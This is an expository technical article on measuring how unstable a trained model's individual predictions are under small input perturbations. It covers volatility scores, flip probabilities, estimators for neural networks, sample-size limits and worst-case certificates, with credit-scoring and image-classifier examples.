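# Finding where a trained model is unstable: robustness scores for individual observations

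## What it means for a prediction to be unstable

A trained model is a function that takes the values of some input variables, such as a borrower's credit limit, latest bill and payment history, and returns a number or a class, such as the probability that the borrower will default next month. Training fits the function's internal numbers to past cases with known outcomes. After that the function stays fixed, and anyone who can run it can find out what it returns for a hypothetical input, such as the same borrower with a bill 1% higher.

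For one observation (one row of data), $x$ denotes the input values and $f(x)$ the model's prediction. With two input variables, $f$ is like a landscape, where the inputs give a position on the map and the prediction is the height of the ground there. This landscape is the model's prediction surface, and the term also applies to models with more inputs. A small change in the input hardly matters where the surface is level, but it can move the prediction a long way where the surface is steep or jagged. Many users also turn the prediction into a decision with a threshold, for instance by declining every applicant whose predicted default probability is above 0.20. The inputs at which the decision changes form the decision boundary, and close to it even a slight change in the prediction can reverse the decision.

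A prediction is unstable when a small change in the input changes the prediction sharply and the real relation between input and outcome does not justify that change. A model can be accurate on average and still make unstable predictions in some regions of the input space.

The opposite of instability is robustness, a term statisticians used well before machine learning researchers did. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined it for estimators, the rules that compute a quantity such as an average from data. He proved, roughly, that an estimator is robust if it depends continuously on the distribution of the data, so that a slight change in the distribution changes the answer only slightly. The definition most often cited for models comes from Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*. A robust procedure gives answers that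 are "insensitive to departures, of a kind which occur in practice, from ideal assumptions". Box was referring to assumptions such as normally distributed errors and did not discuss changes to individual inputs, such as altering a borrower's bill by 1%. His condition that the departures occur in practice is still relevant to such changes, because testing a model with changes that could never occur reveals little about its reliability. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) uses a current definition, taken from the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote, that is closer to the subject of this report. Under this definition, a model is robust if interventions on its input do not change its output beyond a given tolerance. Somebody has to choose the tolerance, and the definition does not specify whether a large change in output might be the right response.

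### Three kinds of model

Much of the work on tabular data compares three kinds of model. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve that turns it into a probability. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and each new tree is fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts all the weights together.

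Model types differ in how their predictions change as the inputs change. In a logistic regression, the slope of the predicted probability $p$ along a variable with weight $w$ is $w\,p(1-p)$, which never exceeds a quarter of $w$ in size, so the weights limit the steepness everywhere. Boosted trees change their predictions in steps, because each tree returns the same value until an input crosses one of its cut points. A tiny change in the input therefore either does nothing or moves the prediction by a whole step. Neural networks usually have continuous prediction surfaces, but these can bend sharply where the training data did little to constrain them.

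### Scores for the whole model

The usual measures of a model summarise its performance over a whole set of observations. Accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly. Log-loss also takes account of how confident the predictions were. For $n$ observations with outcomes $y_i$ (1 for a default, 0 otherwise) and predicted probabilities $p_i$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

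A lower log loss is better. A borrower who defaults adds about 0.11 to the sum if the model predicted 0.9, and about 2.30 if it predicted 0.1. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

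Analysts compute these measures on the training data and again on test data that the model has not seen. The difference is the gap. A wide gap usually means that the model has overfitted, that is, learned accidents of the training data that do not recur. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, a study from the bank Wells Fargo, report the following figures for credit card customers in Taiwan:

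| Model | Log-loss, training | Log-loss, test | AUC, training | AUC, test | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.447 | 0.456 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.008 |
| Boosted trees | 0.406 | 0.433 | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.035 |
| Neural network | 0.421 | 0.442 | 0.792 | 0.765 | 0.027 |

For comparison, predicting a 22% chance of default for every customer, roughly the rate in these data, would give a log-loss of about 0.53. The boosted trees do best on the test data but also have the widest gap, so a bank has reason both to choose them and to be suspicious of them. Because the gap is a difference between two averages, it doesn't show which customers the bank should worry about.

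A more direct check is to perturb the test data by changing the input values slightly, then recompute accuracy or AUC against the known outcomes. Prakash R and colleagues did this 100 times for each model. The boosted trees lost more AUC than the logistic regression but still had the highest AUC of the three models on the perturbed data. This comparison is useful for choosing a model, but it can understate instability because changes in opposite directions cancel. If the perturbations turn five wrong classifications into right ones and five right ones into wrong ones, accuracy is unchanged even though ten people have received a different decision. AUC can miss even more, since it stays the same when every score rises without changing the order.

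### What an average hides

One remedy is to measure how far the predictions move, without using the outcomes. The prediction volatility of an observation is the root mean square change in its prediction over many small perturbations. The mean over all observations, called the average volatility, is a score for the whole model, but it can mislead in a different way.

Take two models and the same 100 loan applicants. Model A has a volatility of 0.02 for every applicant. Model B has a volatility of 0.005 for 90 of them and 0.155 for the other ten. The average for model B is

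$$\frac{90\times0.005+10\times0.155}{100}=\frac{0.45+1.55}{100}=0.02,$$

the same as for model A.

Model B is four times as stable as model A for 90 applicants, but almost eight times as unstable for the other ten. Suppose the lender declines anyone whose predicted default probability is above 0.20, and an applicant's prediction is 0.12. Under model A, a typical movement leaves the prediction between 0.10 and 0.14, so the applicant gets the loan either way. If the applicant is one of model B's ten, a typical upward movement takes the prediction to 0.275, so a rounding difference in the reported bill could decide whether the applicant gets the loan.

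Averaging the squared volatilities would at least show that model B has a problem. This average is 0.0004 for model A and about 0.0024 for model B, six times as much, because squaring gives large values more weight. But it does not identify the ten applicants or show whether they have anything in common. Only the individual scores can do that. If all ten have very small bills, the model needs repair in that region of the data, or a person should review its output there. If they are scattered at random, the remedy is less obvious.

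### Whether accuracy already covers it

Robustness scores would be unnecessary if accurate models were reliably stable, and there is some evidence that they are. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. Each example was presented in 24 ways, using paraphrases, different worked examples in the prompt, stray characters and changed sampling settings. A model counted as robust on an example only if all 24 answers agreed. Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is favourable, they scored 95–97% and were consistent on 81–94% of the reviews. If errors had been independent across the 24 versions, the same success rates would have produced consistent answers on only 33–54% of the reviews. The paper concludes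 that measuring robustness separately may deserve less emphasis, because robustness will emerge as models master the task.

The correlation is strong, but the tasks range from film reviews to graduate-level science questions, and much of it probably arises because harder tasks lower both performance and robustness. It is less useful for choosing between two models for one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in performance but by 22 points in robustness, at 78% and 56%. Even on IMDB, the least consistent model gave conflicting answers on 19% of reviews.

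Brandt and colleagues benchmarked virtual sensors, models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity, such as the temperature of a racing tyre, from sensors that are easier to fit. They trained nine models on each of nine datasets, then corrupted one sensor at a time with ten kinds of fault, including drift, noise and a stuck reading, at 20 levels of severity. ModernTCN, a convolutional neural network, had the lowest error on clean data in six of the nine datasets and the best mean rank, 2.2. Under corruption, its error rose to 2.1 times its clean level on average (a geometric mean over the datasets), and its mean rank on this ratio was the worst of the nine models, 8.1. The error of XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, rose to 1.28 times its clean level.

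Dividing by clean error penalizes a model whose clean error is very low, so the absolute errors are also useful. In estimating heart rate, ModernTCN's error rose from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute and XGBoost's from 9.5 to 12.4, so ModernTCN remained much more accurate despite its higher ratio. For tyre temperature, ModernTCN went from the lowest clean error of the nine models, 2.4, to the highest corrupted error, 11.4, while XGBoost's error rose only from 3.7 to 4.4. The faults in this benchmark reach three standard deviations of the sensor's normal variation, so these results do not measure instability in the narrow sense, which concerns small changes. They do show that the model with the best test score cannot be presumed the most robust.

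### Steep for a good reason

Suppose a model predicts whether a wet road will ice over, and its prediction jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 as the surface temperature falls from 1°C to −1°C. Its volatility near 0°C will be high, as it should be, because water freezes there. A model whose prediction changed gradually around that point would be worse. However, the same jump between 14°C and 12°C would be a fault.

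Sensitivity is any change in the prediction when the input changes. Instability is the part of that change that the real relation between input and outcome does not justify. Volatility measures sensitivity, so high volatility does not by itself show that a model is unstable. Prakash R and colleagues note that a high value may come from a sharp but systematic transition near the observation, which is generally difficult to tell apart from instability. Some tests help, such as checking whether the prediction keeps moving in one direction as a single variable increases, but distinguishing the two also requires knowledge of the subject. Low volatility does not make a model useful either, since a model that returned 0.22 for every borrower would have a volatility of zero.

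American bank regulators once made this distinction in their guidance. In text that dates from 2011, the FDIC (2024), the federal deposit insurer, warned banks that *unexpectedly* large changes in output after small changes in input can indicate an unstable model. Large changes that were expected were not a concern. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and a third regulator replaced that text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which describes testing and validation in more general terms and does not repeat the sentence.

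### Distribution shift and retraining

The term "robustness" is often used for two other problems. The first is distribution shift, in which the population changes but the model doesn't. Prakash R and colleagues list three forms: a change in the inputs (more young applicants), in the overall frequency of the outcome (more defaults in a recession), and in the relation between inputs and outcome (the same debts become harder to repay when interest rates rise). None of these is a small change to one observation, and a model with a perfectly smooth surface can fail under any of them. Shift can, however, make existing instability matter more. If applicants like model B's volatile ten increase to 30 in every 100, the model's average volatility rises from 0.02 to 0.05, even though the model is unchanged.

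Tests of instability compare $f(x)$ with $f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ is one fixed model and $\delta$ is a small perturbation. Retraining produces a new function, so testing its effect means comparing $f_1(x)$ with $f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ come from the same procedure with, for instance, a different sample of data. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) illustrates the difference with two thermometers calibrated by machine learning. Both pass the usual validation, yet they disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. Perturbing the input of either one would not necessarily reveal this. In lending, two models might give the same applicant scores of 0.15 and 0.25, even though each model's predictions vary smoothly near that applicant. With a threshold of 0.20, the decision would depend on which model the bank happened to train.

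## Scores based on random perturbations

With the model held fixed, measuring its stability at one observation only takes running it many times on slightly altered inputs. Prakash R and colleagues do this in three steps for each observation $i$, with inputs $x_i$ and prediction $\hat y_i=f(x_i)$:

1. Draw $K$ small random perturbations $\delta_{i1},\dots,\delta_{iK}$ and add each one to $x_i$.
2. Run the model on every perturbed copy, which gives the predictions $\hat y_{ik}=f(x_i+\delta_{ik})$.
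3. Take the root mean square of the changes $\hat y_{ik}-\hat y_i$.

Written out, the prediction volatility (rPPV, for root perturbed prediction volatility) and the average volatility (ArPPV) are

$$\text{rPPV}_i=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat y_{ik}-\hat y_i)^2},\qquad \text{ArPPV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{rPPV}_i.$$

For a numeric variable $j$, each perturbation is $\delta_{ikj}=b\,\sigma_j\,\epsilon_{ikj}$, where $b$ is the budget, $\sigma_j$ is the variable's standard deviation and $\epsilon_{ikj}$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 1 and the budget is 2%, 99.7% of the perturbations change the variable by less than 0.06.

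Suppose an applicant's predicted default probability is 0.12 and four perturbed copies get 0.13, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.16. The changes are 0.01, −0.01, 0 and 0.04, their mean square is 0.00045, and the volatility is 0.021.

### Mean, maximum or root mean square

Other summaries of the same four changes include the plain mean (0.01), the mean absolute value (0.015) and the maximum (0.04). The plain mean is too low because the rise and fall of 0.01 cancel.

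When the changes follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute change is about 0.8 times the root mean square, so both rank observations the same way. The two measures differ more when most perturbations have no effect and a few have a large one. If one perturbation in 100 moves the prediction by 0.2 and the others don't change it, the mean absolute change is 0.002 but the root mean square is 0.02. The root mean square is therefore better at picking up occasional jumps.

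The maximum is even more sensitive to them, but it depends on how many perturbations the analyst draws. With normally distributed changes, it is typically 2.7 times the root mean square for 100 draws and 3.4 times for 1,000. Two maxima are comparable only if they come from the same number of draws, and even then each rests on a single perturbation. Prakash R and colleagues found that all three summaries ranked their three credit models in mostly the same order, and they chose the root mean square. The summaries could still disagree about which customers are the most volatile.

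Volatility has the same units as the prediction, so a model of house prices has a volatility in dollars. It rises with the budget, and no general threshold marks it as too high. Prakash R and colleagues therefore recommend ArPPV for comparing models, not for judging one model alone. For a predicted probability, a move from 0.01 to 0.02 counts the same as a move from 0.50 to 0.51, although the first doubles the predicted risk. A lender that cares about relative risk could compute volatility on the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where the first move is about 0.70 and the second 0.04.

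### Measuring from the true outcome

An analyst who knows the outcome $y_i$ could measure how far the perturbed predictions are from it, instead of from the original prediction. Expanding the square shows what this would capture:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}(\hat y_{ik}-y_i)^2=\text{rPPV}_i^2+(\hat y_i-y_i)^2+2(\hat y_i-y_i)\,\bar d_i,$$

where $\bar d_i$ is the plain mean of the changes. The second term is the model's ordinary error, and it often swamps the volatility. Take two borrowers who both default. The model gave one of them a probability of 0.10 with a volatility of 0.01, and the other a probability of 0.90 with a volatility of 0.10. If the changes average zero, the root mean square distance from the outcome is 0.90 for the first borrower and 0.14 for the second. The first prediction is badly wrong but stable, and this measure would put it at the top of a list of unstable ones.

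The last term can be negative, so changes can cancel out and this measure can miss instability, as accuracy on perturbed data can. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) define both kinds of measure and note that the error can fluctuate around its unperturbed value under small noise.

Their main measure is the 95th percentile of a network's mean squared error on perturbed test data, divided by its error on clean data. For a network that reads handwritten digits, this ratio reaches 2 when the noise is 0.15 standard deviations. For a network that diagnoses heart disease, it is only 1.94 at a full standard deviation. The heart network is far more robust by this measure, but its error on clean data is 0.106, compared with 0.014 for the digit network. Even when doubled, the digit network's error is about a quarter of the heart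 network's error on clean data.

### What volatility measures when the budget is small

If the prediction surface is smooth, a small enough piece of it is nearly flat, like a tilted plane. Let $g$ be the gradient of $f$ at $x$, that is, the list of its slopes along each variable. Then

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx g^\top\delta .$$

Write the perturbation as $\delta=bS\epsilon$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix of the variables' standard deviations and $\epsilon$ is a normal draw with mean zero and correlation matrix $P$. The change $g^\top\delta$ is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is also normal, with mean zero and variance $b^2\,g^\top SPSg$. With many draws, the root mean square change approaches the square root of that variance:

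$$\text{rPPV}\approx b\sqrt{g^\top SPSg}.$$

If the perturbations of different variables are independent, this becomes $b\sqrt{\sum_j(g_j\sigma_j)^2}$. Suppose the prediction rises by 0.3 for each standard deviation of the latest bill and by 0.4 for each standard deviation of an earlier one. With a budget of 2%, the volatility is $0.02\times\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.01$, and it would be higher if the perturbations moved the two bills together. The score thus measures local steepness, with each slope scaled by its variable's standard deviation.

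The formula also implies that doubling the budget should double the volatility. An analyst can check this by computing the score at one budget and again at twice that budget. If the ratio of the second score to the first is far from 2, the surface bends or jumps within the neighbourhood.

For a logistic regression with weights $w$, the gradient is $p(1-p)\,w$, so

$$\text{rPPV}\approx p(1-p)\times b\sqrt{w^\top SPSw}.$$

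If all customers get noise of the same size and the variables enter the model directly, everything after $p(1-p)$ is the same for every customer, so ranking customers by volatility is the same as ranking them by how close their predicted probability is to 0.5. A customer at 0.5 has 2.8 times the volatility of one at 0.1. For this kind of model, individual scores add no information beyond the predictions. They become informative with models such as neural networks and boosted trees, where the model's slope can differ greatly between two customers with the same predicted probability.

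### Jumps and bends

Boosted trees are flat between cut points, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula gives a volatility of zero. Suppose the prediction jumps by 0.2 when a customer's bill crosses a cut point, and the bill is one noise standard deviation below it. About 16% of the perturbations cross the cut point, and the rest leave the prediction unchanged. The volatility is $0.2\times\sqrt{0.159}\approx0.08$. More generally, for a jump of height $h$ at a distance of $z$ noise standard deviations, the volatility is $h\sqrt{\Phi(-z)}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $z$.

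| Distance to a jump of 0.2 (noise standard deviations) | Share of perturbations that cross | Volatility | Gradient formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.111 | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.080 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.030 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.007 | 0 |

Halving the budget doubles the distance in these units, so it cuts this customer's volatility from 0.080 to 0.030. As the budget shrinks, boosted trees look stable for more customers, but the volatility of a customer exactly at the cut point stays at 0.14. Attacks that search for harmful perturbations by estimating gradients have the same weakness. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found, using cybersecurity classifiers, that these attacks can make XGBoost look more robust than it is.

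The gradient formula can also fail for smooth models. At the top of a narrow ridge, the slope is zero, but every perturbation lowers the prediction. Neither problem affects the sampled score, which uses only the model's outputs. The formula is best used for understanding the score and for quick estimates on smooth models.

### The probability of a flip

When the prediction leads to a decision, a natural question is how often a perturbation would reverse it. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) writes this flip probability as an average over random perturbations:

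$$\text{flip}(x)=\mathbb E_{\delta}\big[\mathbf 1\{\text{class}(x+\delta)\neq\text{class}(x)\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The estimate is simply the share of $K$ perturbed copies that change class.

Volatility and flip probability can rank applicants very differently. If changes in the prediction are normally distributed and a lender declines anyone above 0.20, an applicant at 0.195 with a volatility of 0.01 gets a different decision in 31% of perturbations. An applicant at 0.60 with a volatility of 0.10 almost never does. Flip probability is therefore the better guide to who might receive an arbitrary decision, while volatility is better for finding faults in the surface. Volatility doesn't depend on the lender's threshold, so it can reveal a fault at 0.60 that could matter if the threshold moves.

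*Table2Image* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas when comparing repeated runs with retrained models. Its score is 1 if the predicted class changes, and otherwise half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, a drop in the initially predicted class's probability from 0.501 to 0.499 therefore scores 1, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 scores 0.40.

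*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls the complement, the probability that the class stays the same, average-case robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it probabilistic robustness but defines it in terms of the true class. It averages this probability only over inputs that the model classifies correctly without noise, on the grounds that a wrong prediction that noise doesn't change is merely "robustly wrong".

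That is reasonable for ranking training methods, but each model is then scored on a different set of inputs, which can have a large effect. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which fits the model to deliberately harmful perturbations. The last column below is accuracy multiplied by their score, which is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly both before and after random noise is added.

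| Training | Largest change to a pixel value | Accuracy without noise | Probabilistic robustness | Correct before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 94.9% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 83.8% | 99.6% | 83.5% |
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 94.9% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.12 | 83.8% | 94.9% | 79.5% |

Under the weaker noise, the adversarially trained model has the better robustness score but classifies fewer images correctly. Under the stronger noise, it does better on both measures. Keeping the misclassified observations also makes sense when diagnosing a single model, because a lender does not know the outcomes of new applicants, and a wrong decision that a rounding difference would reverse is worth finding.

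### Why confidence is a poor substitute

A model's confidence in its predicted class costs nothing extra to compute, so it would be convenient if confident predictions were always stable. The case of two classes and a linear model shows why they are not. Let the margin $m(x)$ be the amount by which the predicted class leads the other one, and let $u$ be the gradient of the margin. Add independent normal noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input. The margin becomes $m(x)+u^\top\epsilon$, and $u^\top\epsilon$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert u\rVert$, where $\lVert u\rVert$ is the length of the gradient. The class stays the same as long as the new margin is positive, so

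$$P(\text{no flip})=P\big(u^\top\epsilon>-m(x)\big)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sigma\lVert u\rVert}\right).$$

The ratio $m(x)/\lVert u\rVert$ is the distance from the observation to the decision boundary. Dividing this distance by $\sigma$ expresses it in standard deviations of the noise. Confidence depends only on the margin, not on the slope.

We compare two observations at $\sigma=0.1$. Their slopes differ, so they come from different models or from different parts of one nonlinear model. The margins are log-odds, which the logistic function converts to confidence.

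| | Margin | Gradient norm | Confidence | Distance to boundary | Probability of no flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation A | 1 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Observation B | 3 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The model is much more confident about B than about A, but B is four times closer to the boundary, and noise changes its class 31% of the time, compared with 2% for A. B also shows that the gradient formula for volatility can be inaccurate when a smooth curve bends. The formula gives a volatility of 0.27 for B's predicted probability, but the true value is about 0.48, because typical noise moves the log-odds by 6, which is enough to take the prediction down the S-shaped curve.

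Using the same $\sigma$ for every input works for pixels but not for a table with ages in years and bills in Taiwan dollars. For such data, $\sigma\lVert u\rVert$ becomes $b\sqrt{u^\top SPSu}$, the volatility of the margin. The flip probability is then roughly $\Phi(-\text{margin}/\text{volatility})$.

### More than two classes

With $C$ classes, the prediction stays the same only if the original class stays ahead of all $C-1$ others. Each other class $j$ has its own margin $m_j$, boundary and gradient $u_j$. Adding up the probabilities of crossing each boundary would count some perturbations twice, since a single perturbation can put two classes ahead of the original one.

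The size of the overlap depends on the angles between the boundaries. Suppose two rivals each have a boundary one noise standard deviation from the observation, so that noise crosses each one with a probability of 16%. If the boundaries coincide, the flip probability is 16%. If they are at right angles, the crossings are independent and the flip probability is $1-0.841^2=29\%$. If they are parallel and on opposite sides of the observation, no perturbation can cross both, and the flip probability is 32%.

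Han and colleagues derived an exact formula for linear models that takes the angles into account:

$$P(\text{no flip})=\Phi_{UU^\top}\!\left(\frac{m_j(x)}{\sigma\lVert u_j\rVert}\ \text{for every rival } j\right).$$

Here the rows of the matrix $U$ are the gradients $u_j$, each scaled to length one, so $UU^\top$ contains the cosines of the angles between them. The function $\Phi_{UU^\top}$ is the multivariate version of $\Phi$, which gives the probability that several normal variables with these cosines as their correlations all fall below their respective limits. The formula also holds approximately for noise that is not normal, provided there are many independent inputs and no small group of them dominates.

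When the boundaries are not at right angles, $\Phi_{UU^\top}$ has no simple closed form, and software usually estimates it by sampling. This sampling has one dimension per rival class instead of one per input value, so a CIFAR-10 image requires only nine dimensions instead of 3,072.

### Estimators for curved models

Neural networks are not linear, so Han and colleagues approximate them with linear functions and apply the formula to those. Their Taylor estimator uses the margins and gradients at the observation, which give the linear function tangent to the model at that point. Their MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator averages the margins and gradients over $N$ noisy copies of the observation. With enough copies, this gives the linear function that best fits the model over the whole neighbourhood.

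The Taylor and MMSE estimators differ because of curvature. Suppose an image sits at a peak where the slope is zero and the margin falls equally in all 3,072 directions, as $m(x+\delta)=1-0.05\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. With $\sigma=0.1$, the squared length of the noise is always close to $3072\times0.01=30.7$, so the margin drops to about −0.54 and the class flips almost every time. The Taylor estimator uses the margin and slope at the image itself, which are 1 and 0, so it gives a flip probability of zero. The MMSE estimator uses the average margin under the noise, −0.54, and gets the right answer.

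Averaging does not help when the curvature is concentrated in one direction. Suppose the margin is $1-50\delta_1^2$, where $\delta_1$ is the change to a single pixel. The class flips whenever that pixel changes by more than 0.14 in either direction, which happens 16% of the time. But the average margin is still 0.5, and the slopes on the two sides cancel, so with many copies the MMSE estimator gives a flip probability of zero, as the Taylor estimator does.

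Han and colleagues' error bounds for quadratic boundaries follow the same pattern. The Taylor bound grows with the noise and with the ratio of the largest curvature to the slope. The MMSE bound replaces the largest curvature with the difference between the largest and mean curvatures, so it is zero when the curvature is equal in all directions. For several classes, the paper multiplies these terms over all the rival classes, which understates the possible error because misjudging a single boundary is enough to make the estimate inaccurate. The bounds are a good guide to when the estimators will be inaccurate, but they are not numerical guarantees.

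Han and colleagues tested the estimators on image classifiers, using estimates from 10,000 random samples per image as the ground truth. The MMSE estimator was the most accurate, and the Taylor estimator was slightly less accurate. Both were more accurate under weaker noise. They also stayed accurate over a wider range of noise for networks trained with a penalty on steep gradients, because these networks are closer to linear. The strongest penalty reduced classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 85%. Softmax confidence, the usual class probability from a neural network, was the least accurate estimator and did not correlate strongly with average-case robustness in a network trained without the penalty.

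Neither estimator suits boosted trees, whose gradients are zero. The derivation of the MMSE estimator offers a way around this, because the average slope also equals the covariance between the margin and the noise, divided by $\sigma^2$. Estimating the slope this way requires only the model's outputs, but it would take many more samples.

### What the estimators save

Han and colleagues timed the three methods on 50 CIFAR-10 images, using a network called ResNet-18 and the smallest number of samples at which each method had settled down:

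| Method | Samples per image | Time on a CPU | Time on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | 1 h 41 min 11 s | 19 min 56 s |
| Taylor | none | 8 s | 2 s |
| MMSE | 5 | 41 s | 6 s |

The paper's text reports speed-ups of 35 times for the Taylor estimator and 17 times for MMSE. The times above imply much larger speed-ups on the GPU, roughly 600 and 200 times. The lower figures fit another set of timings in the appendix, in which the GPU processed the samples in batches. In that set, plain sampling took 35 seconds, the Taylor estimator less than one second and MMSE two seconds.

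The batched times are the fairer comparison, because anyone running 10,000 copies of an image through a network on a GPU would batch them. At that speed, plain sampling would take about two hours for a test set of 10,000 images. With only 1,000 samples per image, the 50 images took four seconds, just twice as long as with MMSE. Small models of tabular data usually need much less computation than image networks, so plain sampling will often be fast enough for them, and it requires no assumption about curvature.

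### How many perturbations are enough

If the true flip probability is $q$, an estimate from $K$ independent perturbations has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/K}$, regardless of the number of input variables. For $q=0.10$ and $K=100$, that is 3 percentage points. Halving the error requires four times as many perturbations.

If none of $K$ random perturbations flips an observation's prediction, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its flip probability is below about $3/K$. This limit is 3% for 100 perturbations, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. An observation with a flip probability of 3% has no flips in 100 perturbations about 5% of the time, because $0.97^{100}\approx0.05$. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) develops a more general guarantee of this sort. Its method uses the smallest margin among the random samples to bound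 the probability of misclassification, at a confidence level the user chooses.

When the changes are roughly normal, the relative error of the volatility estimate is about $1/\sqrt{2K}$, or 7% for 100 perturbations. The error is much larger near a jump. For the customer three noise standard deviations from a jump of 0.2, the true volatility is 0.007. In 87% of runs, none of the 100 perturbations crosses the cut point and the estimate is zero. If one crosses, the estimate is 0.02, nearly three times the true value.

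These errors largely average out over thousands of observations, so they matter little for ArPPV, but they matter a great deal for a list of the worst cases. If 10,000 observations all have a true flip probability of 5% and each is perturbed 100 times, about 280 of them will show a flip rate of 10% or more by chance alone, and a search for the most unstable observations will pick those. Drawing a fresh, larger set of perturbations for the listed observations and discarding the first estimates corrects this with little extra computation.

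Very rare flips need a different method. If one perturbation in a million changes the class, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes around 100 million runs of the model. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead uses multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The algorithm draws a set of perturbations and keeps those closest to a flip, say the top tenth. It copies these to restore the original number and moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes it further from a flip than the cutoff for that tenth. It repeats the selection and moves until the selected perturbations change the class. The fractions kept in each round are multiplied to estimate the probability of a flip, so six rounds of one tenth give one in a million. Because some observations may have no flips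 to find, the algorithm stops and returns zero if its running estimate falls below a minimum set by the user. When it reaches a flip, it also produces a collection of perturbed inputs that change the class.

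## Scores based on the worst case or the nearest change of decision

Multi-level splitting estimates how rare a flip is, but for some uses even one small change that reverses the decision is unacceptable. An analyst then needs to know whether such a change exists and how small it can be. Three scores address this, and all use a measure of the perturbation's size, written $\lVert\delta\rVert$. This is usually its straight-line length or the largest change it makes to any single variable. For a table with mixed units, the analyst first divides each variable by its standard deviation.

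The simplest score is a yes or no. An observation $x$ is ε-robust if every input within a radius $\varepsilon$ gets the same class:

$$\text{class}(x')=\text{class}(x)\quad\text{for all }x'\text{ with }\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

The boundary distance removes the need to choose a radius. It is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class:

$$d(x)=\min\{\lVert\delta\rVert:\ \text{class}(x+\delta)\neq\text{class}(x)\}.$$

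The local Lipschitz constant measures steepness instead of decisions. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, define it as the largest change in output per unit of change in input, over all pairs of points $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the neighbourhood:

$$L_x(\varepsilon)=\sup_{x_1\neq x_2}\frac{\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert}{\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert}.$$

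For a smooth model and straight-line distance, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the steepest gradient in the neighbourhood. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the constant for the S-shaped curve in logistic regression is 1/4, correcting a published value of 1. The constant is of little use for boosted trees because it is zero if the prediction has no jump in the neighbourhood and infinite if it has one. It is infinite because two points on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close together.

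The local Lipschitz constant also gives a lower bound on the boundary distance. If the margin at $x$ is $m$ and its steepest slope within a radius $R$ is $L$, then moving a distance $r\le R$ lowers the margin by at most $Lr$. The class therefore cannot change closer than $m/L$ or $R$, whichever is smaller. For the earlier margin of $1-50\delta_1^2$, the steepest slope within a radius of 0.1 is 10, so the class cannot change closer than $1/10=0.1$. The true boundary distance is 0.14, so the bound is conservative.

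### What a certificate proves

A formal certificate is a proof that an observation is ε-robust. It covers every input within the radius, not just a sample of them. Programs called verifiers produce these proofs by calculating limits on what each part of a network can output.

Consider a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,-x)$, and the margin is $1.5-h_1-h_2$. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least $1.5-1-1=-0.5$. This bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out a change of class. But the two neurons can't both be positive for the same input, so splitting the range at zero gives a tighter bound. When $x\ge 0$, $h_2$ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.5. The same bound holds when $x\le 0$, because $h_1$ is then 0. The margin is therefore positive over the whole range, and the class never changes.

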